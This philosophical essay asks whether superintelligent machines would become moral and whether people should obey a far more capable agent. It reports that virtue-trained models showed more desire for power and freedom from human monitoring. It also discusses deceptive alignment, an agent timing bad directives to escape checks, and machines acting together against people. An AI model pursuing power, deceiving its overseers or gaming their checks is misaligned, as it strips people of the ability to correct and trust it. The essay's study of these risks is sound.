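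People sometimes seem to revise their final goals. A man who has lived for money might start to care about his neighbours after a serious illness. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. But then the man's new concern for his neighbours would only be a means of satisfying those drives, which is hard to believe. Dung's other suggestion, that goals may be independent of intelligence in machines but not in human beings, is more plausible. If it is correct, we cannot infer from the human case how reasoning would affect a machine's goals.

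### Binding machines by proof

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to use mathematical proof to bind machines to ethical principles, however intelligent they are, just as no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass because mathematicians have proved it impossible. He relies on Gewirth's 380-page argument that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others. Kornai proposes turning this argument into a formal proof that a computer can check, with no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. If the proof succeeded, he thinks it would override the orthogonality thesis for any machine able to understand it.

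The comparison with geometry overstates how much Gewirth's argument would constrain a machine. If Gewirth is right, a machine that denies our rights would contradict itself, but it could still kill us, whereas no machine can square the circle, whatever it believes. Kornai acknowledges that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with contradictions all the time. He also worries that a machine might not recognise human beings as agents, just as people who believe that goldfish forget everything after three seconds may see them as automata.

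The proof would also have to justify Gewirth's disputed step from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. Writing the argument in a formal language would make this step easier to examine, but a critic could still reject the premise supporting it.

### An ethics of the machine's own

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that a machine would have its own ethics only if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks such a machine might come to agree with us on some questions, since people from different cultures can reach similar conclusions when they share evidence and methods of reasoning. But Lu expects the ethics of a superintelligence to be alien to us and perhaps incomprehensible. Its goals might include spreading intelligence or stabilising the galaxy. It might also conclude that human moral claims are all false,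 or that they only express feelings, and so disregard them.

Lu assumes that a superintelligence would have an ethics, reasoning that it would outperform every human at every cognitive task and that intending to do what is right is one of these tasks. But whether an agent has this intention depends on its goals as well as its abilities. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could outperform us at everything it tried to do without ever trying to do what is right.

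Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to theorems. If they are objective, humans and machines might discover the same ones. But she says that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it, because a free agent can choose to do wrong. If so, Häggström's third condition fails for free agents, and discovering moral truth would not guarantee good conduct.

Sekatskaya thinks that a machine could instead acquire a moral sense from human writing and decide to keep it. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Because we care about babies now, we would refuse to take it, even if we were offered a reward and were sure to suffer no bad consequences. A machine that could rewrite itself might refuse to delete its concern for people for the same reason. This explains how an agent that already cares about others could continue to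 do so. But the paperclip maximizer keeps its goal by similar reasoning, so the example doesn't explain why an indifferent agent would start to care.

In case machines have no such concern, Sekatskaya proposes a contract. Humans would give AI agents legal rights to continue existing and to own the computing resources they need, and in return the agents would obey the law. She argues that they would keep the agreement because war is risky, because they would depend on people to maintain power grids and supply chains, and because other machines would help suppress any that broke it. These are the reasons a Hobbesian contractualist would give, and they weaken as machines come to need people less. She accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work, but thinks starting a war would still endanger it. If the machines could win safely by acting together, only their moral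 sense would protect people.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect greater intelligence to bring greater morality. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 participants. In one, 362 people in the United Kingdom read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, who started with low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. Myers and Everett told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were.

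Participants rated the character on seven-point scales before and after the breakthrough. Ratings of moral understanding rose by about 2.5 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation, which covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 points for OmegaAI. In another study, 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change the character. On average, they expected it to become more morally motivated and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

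These results do not count against the orthogonality thesis, because people could be wrong about how machines work. Participants may also have been thinking of the AI systems they knew. Myers and Everett note that more capable systems currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training.

### What trained systems can show

Safety training can affect much more than the cases it covers. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model, a program that learns to produce text from a large body of human writing. They had trained it to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then trained copies of it on sample answers that followed one of four sets of principles, or "constitutions". Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics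 and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. Some copies learned from 500 safety examples of many kinds, and others from 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts.

The narrowly trained copies became much safer in general, even on kinds of request the researchers had removed from the training examples. They also picked up a broader outlook. A copy that had seen only consequentialist answers about one kind of harm agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones. How far the training carried over depended on the constitution.

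*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) compared models trained on a constitution based on virtue ethics with models trained on a subordinate one, which called for obedience and care for humanity. The virtue models were especially good at refusing to help with things like weapons, harassment and misinformation. But as their safety training increased, they showed more desire for power and for freedom from human monitoring. The subordinate models showed the least desire for these things, but users could more easily get them to do harm. A model that cares for humanity but defers to its user may do little to protect the people that user wants to hurt.

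In both studies, researchers gave copies of the same model different attitudes by showing them different examples. This fits the orthogonality thesis, although none of these models was a superintelligence. The results do not show whether perfect reasoning would lead to concern for others. A model's training and the human writing it learned from are obvious explanations for kind behavior, and a moral rationalist can attribute cruel behavior to bad reasoning, which is common in people too. Even a machine that excelled at every science but ignored our suffering would not refute Parfit. He could say that it was overlooking a reason, like the man who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays, while a follower of Hume could say that it had made no mistake.

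A more informative experiment would train many machines with different goals, without exposing them to human moral opinions, and see whether they all came to care about others as they became more intelligent. If they did, that would be some evidence that reasoning leads to concern, just as several people independently getting the same answer to a sum suggests that the answer is right. But machines that had to work together might all come to value cooperation because it helped them achieve their goals, and stop valuing it when it no longer did.

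The experimenters would also have to decide which machines had reasoned well. If they treated indifference to others as a sign of bad reasoning, they would be assuming the answer. If they looked only at how well each machine achieved its goals, a moral rationalist could deny that this is all there is to reasoning well.

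## Should we obey an agent far more capable than we are?

People may one day have to deal with an agent that is much stronger and better informed than they are, without knowing whether it cares about them. They might have several reasons to obey it. It might punish them if they refused, or know better than they do how they should act. They might also have pledged allegiance to it, or live under norms that it shares with others.

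Someone can have a reason to do as they are told without having a duty to obey. Practical authority is the standing to impose duties on others by giving them directives. A legislature with this authority can give drivers a duty to stay below 55 miles per hour by setting that limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts practical authority with theoretical authority, such as a doctor's authority about a diagnosis, which gives a patient a reason to believe something.

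### Irresistible power

Hobbes argued that irresistible power confers a right to rule. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he says that by nature everyone has a right to everything, including ruling everyone else. Since nobody can enforce this right, people give it up for safety and agree to set up a sovereign. But a man with irresistible power would have no reason to give it up, and could rule the others as he saw fit. Hobbes concludes that God rules "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent".

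Hobbes finds the same lesson in the Book of Job. Job is innocent but suffers, and his friends infer that he must have sinned. God tells them they are wrong, and asks Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes reads this question as an appeal to power. In his view, God could justly make an innocent man suffer, as He does animals, which cannot sin.

This argument shows at most that an irresistible ruler does nothing wrong by ruling, not that anyone has a duty to obey. If everyone starts with a right to everything, the ruler's victims also have a right to run away or fight back, even if they have no chance of success.

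Hobbes thought that good subjects obey the law because it is the law, and not only out of fear. Korsgaard explains his view by comparing a sovereign to a philosophy department that makes its students take logic. The department could explain the benefits of logic to a student at another university, but it could not require her to study it. It has the authority to require this of its own students partly because it can refuse them a degree, but that threat need not be their motive. A student might take the course because she sees its value, because she is afraid of losing her degree, or simply because the department requires it. The last of these motives is the one Hobbes thought good subjects have when they obey the law.

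Korsgaard objects that if a ruler's authority consists only in the power to punish, then "a crime I get away with is no crime at all". On that view, Gyges did nothing wrong in killing the king, since nobody could punish him. Even if a ruler foresaw everything and could punish anyone, so that nobody could get away with a crime, the duty to obey it would still depend entirely on its ability to punish, and would disappear if someone found a place to hide.

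A threat can give people a strong reason to comply without giving them a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher David Estlund's case of a dictator's child who gives an order, where his father's government will respond with violence if nobody carries it out. People have good reason to obey the child, just as they do to leave a valley before a flood. But they would not owe him an apology if they could safely ignore him.

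The seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought that a ruler needs both strength and a just claim to obedience. A ruler could have such a claim because it has done us exceptional good, because it can look after us much better than we can look after ourselves, or because we have agreed to obey it. Korsgaard replies that these facts create a duty to obey only if we already have a duty to be grateful, to accept wise guidance or to keep agreements. This is a serious problem for Pufendorf, who wanted to explain where all duties come from. But people who already accept some duties can still ask whether these include a duty to obey a particular agent.

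### Superior judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea that rulers can earn authority by guiding people better than they could guide themselves. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception of authority, has four parts.

According to the normal justification thesis, an agent normally has authority over us if we would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to us by treating its directives as binding than by weighing those reasons ourselves. According to the dependence thesis, the directives should reflect those same reasons. For example, we already have reason to pay a fair share towards public services, and a good tax law sets the amount.

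Raz also held that an authoritative directive pre-empts some of a person's other reasons, meaning it replaces them instead of being weighed against them. A driver who accepts a speed limit follows it instead of treating it as one more consideration alongside her own estimate of a safe speed. Finally, the matter must not be one that people should decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a team of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would choose himself, though it may still be better for Alf to choose his own.

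Raz developed this view partly in reply to the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who argued that people must always act on their own moral judgement and so can never have a duty to obey. Raz answered that people can use their own judgement to decide that someone else is better placed to judge. On his view, a ruler may have authority over some people and not others. In his example, a pharmacologist knows enough about drugs that she need not defer to the law about which ones are safe, although she should defer to it about other things. If an agent knew more than any human about every subject, no one could claim an exception of this kind, although Alf could still choose his own friends.

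On this theory, the subject's reasons matter, not the ruler's. Suppose a brilliant engineer orders some villagers to build a dam that will help only the engineer. Even if the plan is flawless, the villagers have no reason of their own to build the dam, so the engineer's skill gives them no duty to do it.

A harder case is a ruler that helps its subjects by accident. In an example that the political philosopher Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so incompetent that production will be slower under him than under anyone else. He acts better on his own reasons by following their orders, so the normal justification thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this implication as perverse and suggests that authority can exist only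 within a minimally just system.

The dependence thesis offers another way to avoid this conclusion. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) interprets it as saying that commands have authority only if they come from the ruler's own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons. The Nazis make no such attempt. Similarly, an agent that pursued its own ends and happened to benefit us would not have authority over us, though it might be sensible to go along with it while our interests coincided.

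### When obedience pays

Suppose you choose rightly in 80% of your decisions. A more capable agent would choose rightly for you 95% of the time if it were trying to serve your reasons, but in a share *d* of cases its own aims lead it to direct you wrongly. If you always obey, you will do the right thing in 0.95 × (1 − *d*) of cases. This is better than deciding for yourself only if *d* is less than 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%.

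Even if the agent's judgement were perfect, the limit would rise only to 20%. In general, the limit is 1 minus your accuracy divided by the agent's accuracy, so it never exceeds the share of decisions you would get wrong on your own. People who make many mistakes can therefore gain from obeying an agent whose aims often conflict with theirs. If the agent's judgement were perfect, you could accept a conflict in up to 50% of cases if you were right half the time, but in only 5% if you were right 95% of the time.

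This calculation treats every decision as equally important. Suppose the 95% agent misdirects you in only one case in a hundred. Over a hundred decisions, obeying it gives you about 94 right choices instead of 80, a gain of about 14 units if each is worth 1. But the one bad directive might be to sign over your house. If you lose 20 units by doing that, and would never have done it otherwise, you end up worse off than if you had always ignored the agent. An agent that wanted to exploit you would have good reason to save its bad directives for decisions like this.

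You could try to obey only when the stakes are low or when the agent seems to be right. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that Raz's theory makes this difficult. Quigley imagines that a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and forbids travel between them. Someone lives a few streets from a sick relative who is suffering and cannot get proper care, but the relative's home is in another district. This person has no special knowledge of epidemics, yet has good reason to think the rule should not apply here. To find out whether the law has authority in this case, they have to weigh the reasons for and against traveling themselves, and an authoritative directive is supposed to replace that weighing.

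Raz responded that we should make exceptions only when a mistake is clear. Quigley proposes that we instead develop a habit of obeying good laws, while learning to notice warning signs that tell us to stop and think. An agent that foresaw everything could avoid the original problem, because it would not need one rule for a whole district and could tell this person to cross the street. But it might still give bad directives to serve its own aims, and might be able to do so without showing any of the warning signs we had learned to notice.

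### From expert to boss

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall doubts that superior judgement can create authority. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, discusses Darwall's example of a financial expert. Darwall would save better for his retirement if he treated her instructions as binding, and he has no good reason not to do so. The normal justification thesis therefore seems to give her authority over him. But if he ignores her, he is at most foolish. He has not wronged her, and she has no standing to demand that he comply.

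Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority but denies that she meets his condition. Once she tells Darwall which fund is best and he believes her, he knows it too, so she no longer knows better than he does what he should do. Raz thinks matters are different when people need to coordinate. Before a legislature tells everyone to drive on the left, there may be no fact about which side is better. Its decision gives drivers a reason to keep left, because they can expect others to do the same.

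On this view, an all-knowing agent that told us which medicine to take would be only an adviser. It could have practical authority if it were evacuating a city and assigned each driver a route, because the routes would be safe only if drivers kept to them. That authority would not extend to everything a ruler might want to command.

Raz also denies that a duty to follow a directive must be owed to the person who gave it. His theory explains how someone could have the power to impose duties, and he thinks a person could have this power without a right to be obeyed. If he is correct, a driver who left her assigned route might breach a duty without wronging the agent that assigned it. This answers Darwall, but it also weakens any claim to rule based on superior judgement, because the agent might have no right to demand obedience.

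Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, think that Darwall's example persuades us only because we rarely know what is best for other people. They imagine a teacher who knows exactly what is best for her adult student, and the student has good grounds for believing this. They find it natural to say that she has practical authority over him. They contrast her with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and now tells you to change your life. His directive may be just as good as the teacher's, but you have no good grounds for trusting him, so on their reading of Raz he lacks authority. A superintelligence that appeared without warning would be in the stranger's position.

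Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy" of inferring that someone who knows better is entitled to rule. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, applies this warning to superintelligent AI. Even if a machine's policies were demonstrably better than any human government's, this would not settle whether it had a right to govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by experts partly because no known group of people had enough knowledge and virtue for it. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, so anyone who still opposed its rule would need another objection.

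The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would still dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. The objection is to the machine's power over people, not necessarily to its advice, so someone could follow its evacuation plan while campaigning to limit its powers.

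### Allegiance to a perfect being

Even a perfect being might not be entitled to our obedience. Murphy, who thinks that such a being could rationally ignore our well-being, argues in *God's Own Ethics* that it would necessarily deserve our worship but not necessarily our allegiance. Giving it our allegiance would mean taking its side and subordinating our will to its own. A being's greatness can be a reason to admire it, but it makes sense to let it direct our lives only if its will is favourable enough to our good.

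The perfect being would make no mistakes about what was good for us, but it might be aiming at something else. In the earlier calculation, its accuracy would be 100%, but *d* might be high. Murphy thinks the being could solve this problem by freely binding itself. In the arrangement he prefers, it wills that people follow the standards of practical reason that already apply to them, and that all will ultimately be well for those who subordinate their wills to it. People who obeyed would then never have to act unreasonably, and they would know that obeying would not leave them worse off in the end. Murphy thinks this fits the Bible's accounts of God making covenants with human beings.

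Murphy's arrangement would not guarantee anyone a pleasant life on earth, because a life can contain great suffering and still go well in the end. But it gives the being's subjects a reason to obey other than fear, provided they know that the being has made this commitment and will keep it. A powerful but imperfect agent might make the same promise to win followers and break it when it no longer needed them. Its power would then make allegiance more dangerous, because its followers might have no way to leave.

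### The norms of a cosmic host

Very powerful beings might also have norms that we have reason to respect, even if they never give us orders. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate the cosmos. They could include a god, superintelligent machines, civilisations that span galaxies, or beings running our world as a simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, in which case it would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

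The members of the host might have common norms, perhaps because they developed similar values as they became more advanced or because they reached agreements with one another. Members too far apart to meet could still coordinate by predicting what the others would do. The host might influence us in a similar way. It could act differently in places it controls depending on what it expects us to do here, and we might care what happens in those places.

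If our fate depends on how the host responds to our conduct, we have a prudential reason to follow its norms. Bostrom also suggests moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of these norms, or of an idealised version of them. If moral truth is instead independent of what anyone wants, the host may still know more about it than we do, since it knows far more about almost everything else. This assumes that greater intelligence brings better moral judgement. We may also owe the host the same consideration we owe other people.

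Bostrom supports the last suggestion with everyday examples. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train and everyone else wants the window open, you may have moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it against their will. You may also have reason to follow odd house rules when you are a guest. A new immigrant may have reason to obey mildly harmful laws, even if nobody would notice a violation.

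The train example is persuasive, but it does not depend on the other passengers being powerful. The same reasoning would also give the host a reason to consider what we want. The other two examples assume that the householder or the state already has authority, and that the newcomer arrived by choice. Hume made a related point against philosophers who thought that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared people who stay to a man who was carried aboard a ship without his consent and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Likewise, we did not choose to enter the cosmos, and we cannot leave it to live under other norms.

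Bostrom concludes that if people build a superintelligence, they should try to make it a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms. He thinks it would be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail, and that we should not simply choose whichever way of sharing influence among civilisations seems fairest to us. One possibility he lists is that more powerful civilisations have more votes. Norms produced that way could resemble a Hobbesian bargain, and our moral reason to accept them would be much less clear than our prudential one.

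In 2026, critics questioned several of Bostrom's assumptions. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. Messages between them could take thousands of years to arrive, which would make agreements hard to reach and enforce. And if a rule exists only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, it may be domination rather than a shared norm.

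It is also hard to follow norms without knowing what they are. Hobbes thought that even God could rule by words only if He made them known, since otherwise they would not be laws. Bostrom recognises we know little about what the host wants. He suggests that we imagine how disinterested observers would see our disputes, and keep our options open until we know more. He also thinks a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms require, but we would then have to trust its answer.

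### Telling good direction from bad

Raz said that authorities "must be knowable", meaning that subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise, but argues that without this condition, Raz cannot claim that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgement.

People can trust an agent without understanding its reasoning, as patients often do when they judge surgeons by their results. Rost observes that Raz's theory likewise requires only that subjects can assess a ruler's track record, but thinks even this may be impossible if the ruler is far more capable than they are. A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can monitor the bank and take its powers back. But a superintelligence might understand its supervisors much better than they understand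 it.

Suppose a perfect judge gives you 100 yes-or-no directions, 10 of which are bad because its aims conflict with yours. If your own opinion about each direction is right 80% of the time, you will object to 8 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. A direction you object to therefore has an 8 in 26 chance, or about 31%, of being bad. If you are right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 14%. If you are only guessing, it is 10%, the same as before you formed an opinion.

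The more an agent's foresight exceeds ours, the closer our judgments of its plans come to guesses. We would object to many good instructions and accept bad ones because we could not foresee their effects. Our objections would then be weak evidence about whether the agent was serving our interests, and the agent could truthfully say that people had often objected to instructions that turned out well.

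Good results from the directions we checked wouldn't show that we could trust the agent, because an agent with enough foresight would know which ones we were going to check. If we could check 90 of every 100 and it misdirected us only in the other ten, it would have a perfect record while misleading us 10% of the time. AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem called deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its designers' goals while they are testing it and pursues different ones later.

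Some instructions are easy to check even when they are hard to work out. If a superintelligence tells us the combination of a safe, we only have to try it. But if it tells us to make a sacrifice now to prevent a disaster in a hundred years, and we obey and no disaster comes, our descendants may never know whether the sacrifice was necessary.
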